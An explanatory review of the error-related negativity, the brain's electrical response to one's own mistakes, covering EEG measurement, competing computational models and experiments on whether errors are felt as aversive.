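# The error-related negativity and whether errors have to feel bad

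## What the error-related negativity is, and what it would mean for an error to feel bad

The error-related negativity, or ERN, is the brain's brief electrical response to a person's own mistake. It is a negative voltage, strongest at the front and centre of the scalp, that peaks roughly 50 milliseconds (ms) after a wrong response. "Negative" refers to electrical polarity, not to emotion. Psychologists record the ERN with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Two groups, one in Germany and one in the United States, described it independently around 1990 and connected it with error monitoring. Error monitoring means detecting that one's own response was or may be wrong, and using that to correct it or to adjust later behaviour.

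Since about 2000, many researchers have argued that the ERN is partly emotional, and that people register their mistakes as threats or as distressing events. If so, it is still unclear whether the bad feeling helps people monitor their errors or only accompanies monitoring that would work just as well without it. The same question arises with language models, because they can state how confident they are and revise their own answers, although nobody has shown that being wrong feels like anything to them.

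### One wrong key press

Most experiments on the ERN use the flanker task, in which a person reports the direction of a central arrow while ignoring the arrows beside it. A typical session, such as the one in *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error-Related Brain Activity* (2025), has 304 trials. On each trial, five arrowheads appear for 200 ms and the person presses a left or right key. On half the trials, the outer arrowheads point the opposite way from the middle one. Earlier norms suggest that people get about 11% of trials wrong, or about 33 errors per session. Experimenters need these errors, so they push participants to respond quickly. In *Exploring Longitudinal Associations Among Error-Related Negativity, Perception of Interpersonal Events* (2026), participants whose accuracy rose above 90% in a block of trials saw a message asking them to respond faster.

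Suppose the middle arrowhead points right, its neighbours point left, and the person mistakenly presses the left key. The brain's response begins before the key goes down. Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues (2021), in *ERP CORE*, a public collection of standard EEG tasks with recordings from 40 young adults, found that the voltage on error trials began to differ from the voltage on correct trials about 27 ms before the press. The difference reached half its full size within 3 ms after the press and peaked at 54 ms. The muscles contract before the key closes, which helps explain the early start.

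The finger is still on the key 54 ms after the press. In *Error-Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto-Cancellation of Action Slips*, Pfister, Foerster and colleagues (2025) timed both key presses and releases in a task closely related to the flanker task, with letters instead of arrows. On average, people released wrong keys after 120 ms and right ones after 142 ms. When they released a wrong key quickly, the ERN was larger and peaked earlier, at 52 ms compared with 75 ms for slow releases. The researchers conclude that part of the ERN reflects the cancelling of the movement.

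A second deflection follows, this one positive and further back on the head. Researchers call it the error positivity, or Pe, and link it to noticing the error. *Metacognition in human decision-making* puts its peak 200 to 400 ms later. By then, if the task allows a second key press, the person may have pressed the right key without prompting. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017) describes an early experiment by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt in which people had ten possible responses and corrected all of their own errors without feedback.

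People respond a little more slowly on the trial after an error. In the experiment by Pfister and colleagues, these responses took 460 ms, against 443 ms on nearby correct trials. The difference of about 18 ms may come from caution, or the person may still be paying attention to the mistake. Either way, the fact that the ERN came first does not show that it caused the slowing.

### From raw voltage to a measurement

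The ERN is hard to see on a single trial because ongoing brain activity and electrical interference produce voltages of about the same size. Researchers therefore cut out a stretch of the recording around every wrong key press, line the stretches up at the moment of the press, and average them. Reaction times vary, so if they lined the stretches up at the appearance of the arrows instead, the ERN would fall at a different point in each one and averaging would blur it.

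The arithmetic of averaging limits what researchers can learn from the ERN. Suppose the voltage on each trial is the true response plus random noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the noise is independent across trials, the variances add, so the sum of N trials has a noise variance of Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves a variance of σ²/N and a standard deviation of σ/√N. With single-trial noise of 10 microvolts (µV) and 25 errors, the remaining noise is 10/√25 = 2 µV. Halving that to 1 µV would take 100 errors. With six errors, the fewest that Kappenman and colleagues accepted from a participant, the noise would be about 4 µV.

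Kappenman and colleagues measured an average difference between error and correct trials of −9.26 µV over the first 100 ms after the press. Noise of 2 µV is small compared with that difference, and nobody doubts that the ERN exists. But individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.9 µV, and much of the argument about emotion concerns why one person's ERN is larger than another's. A few microvolts of leftover noise make those comparisons much less reliable. The noise that survived averaging was about 2.3 µV for errors but only 0.4 µV for correct responses, because people make many more correct responses than errors. These figures also include some real variation from trial to trial.

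Noise can also bias a result. Some researchers score the ERN by its most negative point, which noise tends to make more extreme. People make fewer errors when asked to be accurate, so their error averages are noisier and their peaks can look larger. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* (2023) proposes that this partly explains the well-known finding that the ERN grows when accuracy matters more. A larger ERN in these studies therefore need not mean that people mind their errors more. Using the mean voltage over a fixed time window avoids most of the problem.

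Correct responses also produce a dip, called the correct-response negativity, which has the same timing as the ERN and much the same position on the scalp but is smaller. Grabowska, Sondej and Senderecka (2024), in *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring*, report that some researchers interpret it as a sign of doubt about a response that was in fact right. They add that it may or may not be a weaker form of the same component as the ERN. Because correct responses produce this dip, many studies report a difference score, the voltage after errors minus the voltage after correct responses. In a sample of more than 700 people, *Opposing effects of childhood abuse and neglect on neural performance monitoring* (2026) gives averages of −1.49 µV after errors and +1.66 µV after correct responses, a difference of −3.15 µV. (A "negativity" can average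 above zero because it is superimposed on slower positive voltages.) Subtraction removes whatever brain activity the two kinds of trial share, but it makes the score ambiguous, because a large difference can come from a strong reaction to errors or a weak one to correct responses.

None of these choices has become standard. Paul, Paping and Wacker (2026), in *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error-Related Negativity*, examined 202 studies and found that only two, which drew on the same project, shared the same full analysis. About 63% used the flanker task, and 69% relied mainly on the electrode FCz, on the midline a little in front of the crown. The most common time window length, 100 ms, appeared in only 39%. Of the 546 studies that met their criteria, 13 had set a plan for analysing the EEG in advance. So when two studies report conflicting results on emotion and the ERN,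 a difference in method is always a possible reason.

### Where the signal comes from

The main proposed source of the ERN is the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). This is the front part of the cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain and curves around the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves. *Metacognition in human decision-making* cites an experiment that recorded EEG and functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, at the same time. From trial to trial, the size of the ERN rose and fell with activity in one small part of the ACC and nowhere else.

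Scalp voltages alone cannot show where the ERN is generated, since many different arrangements of active tissue would produce the same pattern. Besides the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), Grabowska and colleagues list two other candidates, the supplementary motor area and the region just in front of it, both of which help prepare movements. *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* warns against treating the ERN and cingulate activity as the same thing, and notes that lateral prefrontal, orbitofrontal and motor cortex may also contribute. Researchers therefore cannot treat the ACC's response to something unpleasant on a brain scan as a measure of the ERN, or a large ERN as a measure of ACC activity.

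Inconsistent naming adds to the difficulty. Older schemes divide the ACC into parts and call the upper, rearward one the dorsal ACC. A newer scheme, which *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) sets out, divides the cingulate into four regions by the structure and connections of its cells, and places most of the dorsal ACC in a separate region, the midcingulate cortex. *The cingulate cortex and limbic systems for emotion, action, and memory* (2019) calls the part above the corpus callosum the "supracallosal" ACC, and notes that it may overlap with what others call anterior midcingulate cortex. Papers can therefore use different names for nearly the same tissue, or use "ACC" for places some distance apart. The second problem matters a good deal for any argument that errors and pain share a region.

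### Four things that "affective" can mean

When researchers call the response to errors affective, they may have any of four things in mind.

- **Registering the error as bad.** Some process gives the event a negative value, relative to what the person was trying to do, and that value can steer learning or action. The technical word is valence: the goodness or badness that a state has for the system that is in it.
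- **A defensive response.** The body prepares for threat. The usual laboratory measure is the startle blink, which grows stronger when a sudden noise catches a person in a threatening situation.
- **Felt distress.** The error is unpleasant to experience, as a pang or a flash of annoyance. The most direct evidence is what people report.
- **A lasting disposition to negative affect.** Some people are more prone than others to worry, anxiety or low mood, over months and across situations. Researchers measure this with questionnaires, and it describes a person where the other three describe an event.

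These can occur separately. An anxious person may be calm during a dull computer task. A blink may grow stronger in someone who feels nothing in particular. Someone who discovers a mistake in a tax return a week late may be very distressed, long after any ERN could have occurred. A chess program's evaluation of its position drops after a blunder, which is at least a minimal form of registering an event as bad, even though the program has no body to defend.

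The looseness of the word affects how one reads the literature. Grabowska and colleagues, for instance, divide theories of the ERN into cognitive theories and theories concerned with affect and motivation. The second group includes one theory that the ERN is a signal for learning from bad outcomes and another that it reflects the rapid mobilisation of defences. The learning theory requires only that some process registers an outcome as worse than it might have been, so even strong evidence for it gives no reason to think that the person felt anything. A stronger startle blink after errors would be evidence of a defensive response, but it would take a further argument to show that the person was distressed.

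### Three claims about affect and error monitoring

Claims about the role of affect in error monitoring are similarly loose. The most modest is that negative affect accompanies error monitoring, which can be tested by measuring both on the same errors. Greg Hajcak and Dan Foti did this in 2008 by playing startling noises to 31 college-aged participants during a flanker task. *Revisiting Defensive Motivation and the Error-Related Negativity*, which repeats their study at several sites, describes it as an influential test of whether errors set off defensive reactions and whether the ERN predicts their strength. Even a perfect correlation would not show which influences the other. Detecting the error might cause the defensive reaction without the reaction having any effect on detection.

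A stronger claim is that negative affect changes error monitoring. To test this, researchers have to alter affect and see whether monitoring changes too. *The misattribution of emotions and the error-related negativity* attempts this by repeating a 2012 experiment by Michael Inzlicht and Timour Al-Khindi, who had reported a smaller ERN when participants attributed their emotions to the wrong cause. As with any manipulation of the ERN, the results are hard to interpret because the size of the ERN is only an index of monitoring. If a manipulation shrinks the ERN but people still catch and correct as many errors as before, it is not clear that the manipulation has changed how well they monitor.

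The strongest claim is that error monitoring needs negative affect. Evidence that affect changes monitoring is not enough to show this, because something can influence a process without being necessary for it, as coffee can change how fast someone types. A better test is whether monitoring still works when the affect is missing. If people who feel no distress at their errors still detect and correct them well, then human error monitoring does not need felt distress. If a machine that feels no distress can do the same, then error monitoring in general does not need it, though human brains might still be built so that monitoring and distress go together.

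How plausible it is that error monitoring requires affect depends heavily on the kind of affect. The claim that monitoring needs some process to register errors as bad is close to true by definition, since a system that gave right and wrong responses the same value would have no basis for correcting either. (Detection might need only a signal that the actual movement didn't match the intended one, though, and whether that already counts as "bad" is debatable.) The claim that monitoring needs a defensive response is about bodies, and experiments can test it. The claim that it needs felt distress is much bolder, and is usually what people mean when they ask whether errors have to feel bad.

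## Models that explained error detection without feeling, 1990 to 2004

Long before anyone studied the ERN, Rabbitt (1966) timed how quickly people corrected their own mistakes in tasks with four or ten possible responses. The corrections were 100 to 150 ms faster than equivalent correct responses. They should have been slower if people had to notice the mistake and then work out the right answer from the beginning. Most likely, people were already preparing the right response when they pressed the wrong key. Errors slowed the next response somewhat, but Rabbitt found no other after-effect on speed.

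Two years later, the Soviet neurophysiologist Natalia Bekhtereva used recordings from electrodes implanted in patients' brains to describe a response to mistakes, which she called an "error detector". Several scalp recordings from the 1980s also show something like the ERN, but researchers began studying it in its own right only after 1990.

### Two discoveries of the same signal

Michael Falkenstein's group in Dortmund published first. *Effects of errors in choice reaction tasks on the ERP* (Falkenstein, Hohnsbein and colleagues, 1990) reported how errors change the event-related potential (ERP), the averaged voltage trace around an event. *Effects of crossmodal divided attention on late ERP components* (1991) gave a fuller account. Participants responded with either hand to something they saw or heard. The signals always came through the same sense in one condition and switched at random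 between sight and hearing in the other.

When the researchers subtracted the average for correct trials from the average for errors, they found a large negative deflection at the front and centre of the head, which they called the "NE". They also found a slower wave further back, which corresponds to what is now called the error positivity. Both appeared larger when the researchers aligned the recordings to the response rather than the stimulus, and they proposed that the two reflect different stages of error processing. The NE after sounds peaked much later when people had to divide their attention between hearing and sight, which makes sense if the signal depends on how soon the person finishes identifying the stimulus.

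In the United States, William Gehring, Michael Coles and colleagues at the University of Illinois discovered the signal and named it the error-related negativity (ERN). Their 1993 paper, *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, reported that the ERN was larger when people tried to be accurate and smaller when they put speed first, and that its size was related to their attempts to compensate for the mistake. The accuracy result suggested to Coles that the ERN depends on how much an error matters to the person. Noise in the averages may account for some of the increase, as the previous section explained. Each of the three main models has its own explanation for the rest, and none requires people to mind their errors.

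### Comparing the response made with the response intended

Both groups first explained the ERN as the result of a comparison. In a flanker task, a person often presses a key before working out which way the middle arrow points. The brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the muscles. Meanwhile, the person continues to identify the arrow, and this soon establishes the correct response. A comparator checks the copy against the correct response, and any difference produces the ERN. Because the copy exists before the key closes, the comparison can begin before the person sees or feels the press, which fits the ERN's early start.

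A simple way to put this into numbers is to count the features of the response that are wrong:

m = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|

Here xᵢ is a feature of the intended response, such as the hand or the finger, yᵢ is the same feature of the actual response, and each is coded 0 or 1. The mismatch m is 0 for a correct press, 1 for the correct hand with the wrong finger, and 2 when both hand and finger are wrong. If the ERN reflects m, it should be largest in the last case. *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing* (Holroyd and Coles, 2002) describes a 1995 experiment in which participants chose among four buttons, two for each hand. Their ERNs were largest when both hand and finger were wrong.

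Recordings from monkeys fitted the comparator model. The physiologist Vernon Brooks and colleagues found electrical responses to errors in the monkey anterior cingulate cortex, and Brooks suggested in 1986 that this region compares the outcome of an action with its intent. The model can also explain the correct-response negativity, since the comparison produces a mismatch if someone misread the stimulus or is unsure which key they pressed.

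A comparator also explains the accuracy result. People who are trying to be accurate probably identify the stimulus more thoroughly, so the comparator has a clearer specification of the correct response when they make an error.

Feedback is harder for the model to explain. Miltner, Braun and Coles (1997), in *Event-Related Brain Potentials Following Incorrect Feedback in a Time-Estimation Task*, asked people to press a button when they thought one second had passed. Six hundred milliseconds later, a visual, auditory or tactile signal told them whether they had been close enough. Negative feedback produced a negative deflection much like the ERN. Researchers now call this deflection the feedback-related negativity, or FRN. Participants had made their best guess and learned that it was wrong only from the feedback, so the comparator had no late-arriving specification of the right movement to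 use. The comparator could instead compare outcomes with goals, as Brooks's wording allows, but the model would then need to explain what the system expected and how bad the outcome was, which a count of wrong features cannot do.

### Two responses active at once

In 2001 Matthew Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the anterior cingulate cortex responds to conflict, which occurs when two incompatible responses are active at once. In 2004 Nick Yeung, Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen worked out how this could produce the ERN. Their model is a small neural network with one unit for the left key and another for the right. Each unit inhibits the other, and the first to reach a threshold triggers its key.

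The model measures conflict by multiplying the activations of rival units by the strength of the connection between them:

conflict = −Σ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

The sum is over all pairs of units, and a is a unit's activation. The weight of the connection between two units, w, is negative because the units inhibit each other. With two units and w = −1, conflict is the product of their activations.

Suppose the person has just pressed the wrong key. The wrong response is still active at 0.7, and the correct one has risen to 0.6, so conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. After an easy correct press, the correct response might be at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.1, so conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Conflict is nearly five times as high after the error, although total activation is only 1.3 times as high. The product is high only when both responses are strongly active, and it is zero if either response is inactive.

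On an error trial, the outer arrows push the wrong response over the threshold before the person has focused on the middle arrow. After the key press, information about the middle arrow keeps arriving and activates the correct response while the wrong one is still fading, so the two conflict. On a difficult trial that the person gets right, the conflict comes before the key press, and the correct response then suppresses the wrong one. The model therefore predicts an ERN after errors and a similar negative deflection before correct responses on difficult trials.

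This network doesn't compare the response with a correct answer, but a system could still detect many errors with the rule "if conflict is high just after a response, the response was probably wrong". The late activation of the correct response would also produce the fast corrections that Rabbitt timed. When people try to be accurate, they attend more closely to the middle arrow, so the correct response becomes more active after a slip. If its activation reached 0.8 in the example, conflict would rise from 0.42 to 0.56.

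Holroyd and Coles raised several objections to an earlier version of this account. They describe a test in which Marten Scheffers estimated conflict by multiplying the muscle activity in the two responding hands. Among trials with the same estimated conflict, the ERN was larger when the response was wrong, so the signal seems to follow errors more closely than conflict. The test is not decisive, because muscle activity measures competition in the brain only indirectly, and activation that never reaches the muscles could still differ between correct and incorrect trials.

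Feedback is a more serious problem for the conflict account. When someone learns that they misjudged the length of a second, they are no longer choosing between two movements, and it is hard to see which responses would be in conflict. But the account does explain why many brain scans show more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex when responses compete, even if the person makes no error. Holroyd and Coles accepted that the region may well monitor conflict, but denied that the ERN is a sign of it.

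### An outcome worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles based their own model on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The idea originally involved feelings. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described a "law of effect", under which actions that lead to satisfaction become more frequent. Many neuroscientists long thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger, supported such learning by making rewards pleasurable.

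Wolfram Schultz and colleagues changed this view by recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys. In a typical task, a monkey pressed a lever when a green light appeared and received a reward. At first the neurons fired when the reward arrived. After the monkey had learned the task, they fired at the light instead, and if the reward failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment the reward was due. Holroyd and Coles concluded that dopamine does not carry the pleasure of the reward, since the neurons became active before the monkey had consumed anything. This assumes that a monkey feels no pleasure in anticipation. The firing looked more like a prediction error, the difference between the actual outcome and the expected one.

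The formula for that difference is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the reward the system predicts from its situation just before an event, and V(s′) is the reward it predicts just afterwards. The term r is any reward that arrives at that moment. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

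Count a correct trial as worth 1 and an error as worth 0. On an easy task where a person gets 80% of trials right, the expected value before the press is V(s) = 0.8. A wrong press brings no reward and leaves none to expect, so r = 0 and V(s′) = 0:

δ = 0 + γ × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

On a hard task where the person is right half the time, V(s) = 0.5 and the same mistake gives δ = −0.5. With γ = 1, a correct press gives +0.2 on the easy task and +0.5 on the hard one. The error on the easy task produces a larger signal because the person had more reason to expect success. This offers another explanation for the accuracy result, since careful people get more trials right and so expect success more, which makes the signal larger when they make an error.

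Holroyd and Coles proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep below the cortex, calculate these values. In their model, dopamine neurons fire less when δ is negative. This releases neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex from inhibition, and their activity produces the ERN. The anterior cingulate cortex acts as a filter that selects which of several competing systems controls the muscles, and it uses the dopamine signal to learn which system to select.

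The model predicts that the signal moves from the feedback to the key press as people learn. Before someone knows which key is right for a picture, pressing a key doesn't change the expected value, so δ is zero at the press and negative when the feedback shows an error. Once they know the rule, expected value drops to zero as soon as they press the wrong key, so δ is negative at the press. The feedback then only confirms the error, so δ is zero when it arrives.

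To test this, Holroyd and Coles had 15 people learn by trial and error which of two buttons to press for each of six pictures. After each press, a carrot or a lettuce on the screen showed whether they had won or lost a cent. For two of the pictures, one button always won and the other always lost. For another two, the outcome was random. One of the last two pictures always brought a win and the other a loss, whichever button people pressed.

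With the consistent pictures, the negativity averaged −6.4 µV after wrong presses and −1.5 µV after the feedback. With the random pictures, it averaged −0.4 µV after the press and −4.1 µV after the feedback. The negativity also shifted toward the press within blocks of trials, which neither rival model predicted. For the consistent pictures, the response to the press exceeded the response to the feedback by about 2 µV in the first ten trials and by nearly 8 µV in the last ten.

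The model fit less well when outcomes were fixed. Once people have learned that a picture always brings a loss, neither the press nor the feedback should change their expectations. In the simulation both signals fell almost to zero, but in people they were still −3.1 and −1.5 µV at the end of the blocks. Holroyd and Coles suggested that people kept searching for a winning strategy after the simpler learning system would have stopped. They also noted that the measurement might be at fault, because it compared responses to two different pictures.

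Their second experiment tested the effect of expectation. Fifteen people each completed 4,800 trials of a flanker task with the letters H and S, in which one central letter was four times as common as the other. The ERN was larger for the kinds of trial people got right more often. The researchers had expected conflicting outer letters to impair error detection and shrink the ERN.

| Kind of trial | Accuracy | δ after an error, if V equals accuracy | ERN (µV) |
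|---|---|---|---|
| Common central letter, different outer letters | 93.9% | −0.94 | −9.2 |
| Rare central letter, same outer letters | 60.8% | −0.61 | −4.5 |
| Rare central letter, different outer letters | 31.4% | −0.31 | −3.3 |

The lower two ERNs did not differ reliably, but the contrast with the top row is large, and it remained when the researchers compared errors with similar reaction times. The result is still compatible with the conflict model. People prepare for the common letter, so when they make an error on a trial with that letter, a well-prepared correct response competes with the wrong one. The comparator model can explain the result in a similar way, since people identify an expected letter more easily than a rare one.

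The learning model has a more basic limitation as an account of error detection. Expected value can fall when someone presses the wrong key only if the system can already tell that the key is wrong for that stimulus. In the flanker simulation, Holroyd and Coles supplied that knowledge at the start by giving every correct pairing of stimulus and response a value of +1 and every incorrect pairing −1, to represent the task instructions. The model explains how the size of the signal changes with experience, but it assumes much of what the comparator was meant to explain. It also does little to explain Rabbitt's fast corrections, because a signal that improves later responses does not by itself supply the correct key press on the current trial.

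### The prediction-error account in thirteen laboratories

Clay Holroyd had proposed a model in which the response to feedback, the FRN, reflects a prediction error. If so, the FRN should depend on what people expected as well as on whether the outcome was good or bad. In 2005 Greg Hajcak, Holroyd and two colleagues reported that it did not depend on expectations. In their first experiment, 17 people learned how many of four doors hid a small prize, then guessed which door had one. The FRN differed between wins and failures to win but did not vary with the odds.

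*Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (Paul, Angus and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in thirteen laboratories and analysed data from up to 360 people. It was part of #EEGManyLabs, an international project that repeats influential EEG experiments with plans fixed in advance. On each of 240 trials, a number showed whether one, two or three of four doors held a prize, so the chance of winning was 25%, 50% or 75%. The participant picked a door and then saw either a plus sign (a win of a few cents) or a circle (no win). The program had set the outcomes in advance.

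This time the odds affected the FRN, which Paul and colleagues measured as the voltage after no reward minus the voltage after a reward. The difference was −7.6 µV when the outcomes were expected, −9.0 µV when the odds were even and −9.7 µV when the outcomes were unexpected. Every laboratory found a larger difference for unexpected outcomes, but only four found a statistically significant effect in their own data. The researchers estimate that a study of 17 people would have only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the 2005 result was probably a false negative.

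That removes an objection to the learning model but gives it only limited support. With a 75% chance of winning, a win gives δ = 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 and a failure gives −0.75. With a 25% chance, a win gives +0.75 and a failure gives −0.25. The two expected outcomes therefore differ by 0.5, and the two unexpected ones by 1.5. If voltage were proportional to δ, the FRN would have tripled, but it grew by about 27%, and winning or failing affected the voltage much more than expectation did.

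Some of that growth may also be noise. The design included 20 trials for each unexpected outcome and 60 for each expected one. Paul and colleagues followed the original study in scoring the FRN by its peak, which noise tends to exaggerate when there are few trials. When they used the mean voltage instead, the evidence for an effect of expectation was weak at the front of the head and favoured no effect further back.

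On balance, the signal was sensitive to outcomes that were better than expected, whereas Holroyd and Coles had explained the ERN by outcomes that were worse than expected. In the main analysis, an unexpected reward raised the voltage by 1.25 µV compared with an expected one, while an unexpected failure lowered it by only 0.34 µV, which could easily be chance. The analyses that used mean voltages gave the same pattern, though one that used peaks with more modern data cleaning gave the opposite. The task may be partly responsible, because participants never lost money and had little reason to care about seeing a circle. They were also guessing, with no right answer to learn, so the task tested the response to feedback, not whether a prediction error produces the ERN after a wrong key press.

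Paul and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that the FRN may reflect an early stage of "liking" an outcome, and a later brain response how much the person wants it. This would bring back the pleasure that Holroyd and Coles had removed from their account of dopamine. But the ratings Paul and colleagues analysed measured how closely people had attended to the odds and outcomes, not whether they liked winning, so the results fit a reward signal with or without pleasure.

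### Evaluation and feeling in the three models

The three models differ in how far they treat an error as bad. The comparator only detects that two descriptions of a movement differ. The conflict model evaluates even less, because the product of two activations is the same whichever response was correct. A high value is useful as a warning, but the network would calculate it the same way if conflict were harmless. Only the learning model has valence in the sense of the previous section, because a negative δ means that things have become worse relative to a goal, and the system changes its behaviour as a result.

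None of the models includes a defensive response or felt distress. Holroyd and Coles did allow for emotion, since the anterior cingulate cortex receives input from regions such as the amygdala, which is important for responses to threat. In their model, one of the systems competing for control of the muscles might be geared to avoiding pain above all else. But such a system only proposes actions. The error signal that determines which proposals are used is a single number, and a computer simulation that reproduced much of the human data calculated it.

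Models that do not include distress predict an ERN that grows with accuracy, expectation or the size of a mistake, so such growth is not in itself evidence of distress. Researchers who argued from 2000 onwards that the ERN is partly emotional therefore needed other evidence. The models do not show that people feel nothing when they make mistakes, because a model can reproduce the size of a voltage while leaving out something that happens at the same time or even helps to cause it.

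## The evidence that errors are aversive, 2000 to 2008, and how it has replicated

The anterior cingulate cortex is involved in pain, depressed mood and other kinds of distress. The ERN probably comes from the same region, so Luu, Collins and Tucker (2000) proposed in *Mood, personality, and self-monitoring* that it might be part of an emotional response to mistakes. They recorded the ERN in college students and measured their unpleasant mood and negative emotionality, a personality trait. Early in the experiment, students who scored high on these measures had larger ERNs than those who scored low.

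The rest of the session fitted the proposal less well, because the distressed students gradually disengaged from the task and their ERNs shrank. Moser, Moran and colleagues (2014), in *The case for compensatory processes*, point out that negative affect in this experiment was associated overall with a smaller ERN. Almost any result will fit the proposal if a large ERN counts as distress and a small one as withdrawal from distress, although people who hate making mistakes may plausibly stop trying eventually. The conflict model can also explain the shrinkage without emotion, because there is less conflict after a slip when people attend less closely.

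Comparing distressed and contented students also gives little information about what happens at the moment of an error, so researchers had to measure responses to the errors themselves.

### Sweat, heart rate and the frowning muscle

Hajcak, McDonald and Simons, in *To err is autonomic* (2003), looked for responses to errors in the autonomic nervous system, which controls involuntary functions such as sweating and heartbeat. Twenty-two students saw red or green arrows and pressed a key according to the colour, ignoring the direction. More than five seconds passed between trials, which left time for the body to react. The researchers compared each person's errors with an equal number of equally fast correct responses, so differences in speed or number of trials could not explain the results.

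Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, went up by about 0.29 microsiemens after errors and by 0.13 or less after correct responses. Heart rate fell about 0.6 beats per minute below its level before the arrows appeared when people made errors, whereas it rose by about 0.8 after correct responses. Whether the arrows pointed towards the wrong hand made no reliable difference, so these reactions seem to follow errors rather than conflict between responses.

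The ERN did not predict either reaction. Across people, its correlation with skin conductance was 0.05, and its correlation with the slowing of the heart was not statistically significant. Skin conductance was related to the error positivity (r = 0.55) and to how much people slowed down on the next trial (r = 0.57). Hajcak and colleagues suggested that people who make an error both know it and "feel" it, and that the error positivity is the brain signal most closely tied to this bodily experience. They did not report asking the participants what they felt. The sample was also too small to rule out a link with the ERN, because with 20 people a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.48.

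A larger problem is that sweating and a slower heart do not show that an event was unpleasant. Both are also part of the orienting response, in which people turn their attention to something new or important. Sweating increases with arousal, whether the cause is good or bad. The heart slows briefly when people take in something interesting, and it can also slow early in a response to threat. In this experiment people made errors on only about 6% of trials, so an error would have stood out even to someone who did not mind making it.

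A frown seems closer to an expression of displeasure. For *In Your Face* (2013), Lindström, Mattsson-Mårn and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the corrugator supercilii, the muscle that draws the eyebrows together. Part of the midcingulate cortex connects to this muscle through the brainstem, so the researchers suspected that the muscle might respond to errors as the ERN does.

Participants in Stockholm judged whether faces were male or female. One sex appeared on 75% of trials, so people got used to one key and often pressed it by mistake when the other sex appeared. A coloured frame signalled whether errors in that block carried no risk, a low risk or a high risk of electric shocks afterwards. The number of shocks did not depend on performance, although all 22 people in the main group believed it did. A control group of 14 received shocks on the same schedule but knew their errors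 had no effect on the shocks.

In the main group, the muscle was more active after errors than after correct responses within 100 ms of the key press, about when the ERN occurs. Activity after errors was highest when the risk of shocks was high, and it was reliably greater than after correct responses only in that condition. People also slowed down more after errors with stronger muscle activity. The control group showed no difference between errors and correct responses, so the main group was not frowning simply because shocks were coming.

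This is better evidence of a negative reaction than sweating is, but it mostly concerns errors that people expect to be punished for. A frown can also be a sign of effort. Early in difficult trials, before the key press, stronger activity in the same muscle predicted a correct response, which is hard to explain as displeasure at a mistake. Lindström and colleagues did not record EEG, so they could not test whether the muscle activity and the ERN rise and fall together.

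### Errors that cost more

If the ERN is part of an emotional response, it should be larger when an error matters more. Instructions to be accurate enlarge it, but they also change how people behave. In *On the ERN and the significance of errors* (2005), Hajcak, Moser and colleagues tried to vary how much errors mattered without changing performance.

In their first experiment, students did a flanker task in which the number 5 or 100 appeared before each set of arrows. This was how many points they could earn on that trial. They believed they would exchange the points for money, but everyone received $5. Among the 20 students analysed, the ERN was larger after errors on 100-point trials than on 5-point trials, and 17 of the 20 showed this pattern at an electrode on the crown of the head. The students responded about equally fast on both kinds of trial and made similar numbers of errors, an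 average of 15 on 5-point trials and 18 on 100-point trials.

The second experiment used social pressure. For half the session, a research assistant sat about half a metre from the participant and claimed to be comparing their performance with other students'. For the other half, the assistant was out of the room. The 18 people in the analysis again had larger ERNs when more was at stake, with no reliable change in speed or accuracy. In both experiments, the manipulation affected the response to errors but not the smaller dip after correct responses, which suggests that it did more than make people generally more alert. Hajcak and colleagues scored the ERN by its mean voltage, which avoids the problem of noisy peaks that complicates some of the work on accuracy.

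The unchanged behaviour makes an explanation based on conflict harder, though not impossible, because people might process the stimulus more thoroughly after the key press without performing any differently. The learning model of Holroyd and Coles has less difficulty. Someone who gets 93% of trials right can expect about 93 points from a 100-point trial. An error removes that expectation, so

δ = 0 − 0.93 × 100 = −93

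On a 5-point trial, the same error gives δ = −4.65. The voltage grew by far less than twentyfold between 5-point and 100-point trials, so the brain would have to compress the values or adjust them to the task. But the model predicts the direction of the effect without reference to distress, and it can treat other people's approval as another kind of reward. Students who made an error on a 100-point trial also lost nothing they already had. They only missed a gain, so the larger ERN could reflect how much they wanted the points as easily as how much they disliked the mistake.

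The effect also had a mixed history. Hajcak and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Pailing and Segalowitz in which some correct responses earned more than others. Costly errors did not produce larger ERNs in every participant. The effect was stronger in more neurotic people and weaker in more conscientious ones.

A project within #EEGManyLabs plans to repeat both of the 2005 experiments in several laboratories, with at least 126 people in each experiment after exclusions. *Revisiting the link between error significance and the error-related negativity* describes the plan and predicts the same pattern as in the original, but gives no results. Based on the original statistics, the effects of value and of being watched were both about 0.6 standard deviations. With 126 people each, the new experiments should have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, so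 they could detect the effects even if the true sizes are less than half the original estimates.

### The startle blink after an error

Hajcak and Foti measured the startle blink to separate defence from orienting. Threats such as an expected electric shock strengthen the blink, whereas pleasant pictures, which also hold people's attention, tend to weaken it. A stronger blink is therefore a more specific sign of threat than sweating.

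In *Errors Are Aversive* (2008), Hajcak and Foti had 31 undergraduates do 240 trials of a flanker task. On some trials, a 50 ms burst of white noise at 105 decibels came 300 ms after the key press. The ERN was over by then, so the noise could not distort it on that trial. The researchers used electrodes under the left eye to measure the blink that followed, taking the peak activity of the muscle around the eye between 20 and 120 ms after the noise began.

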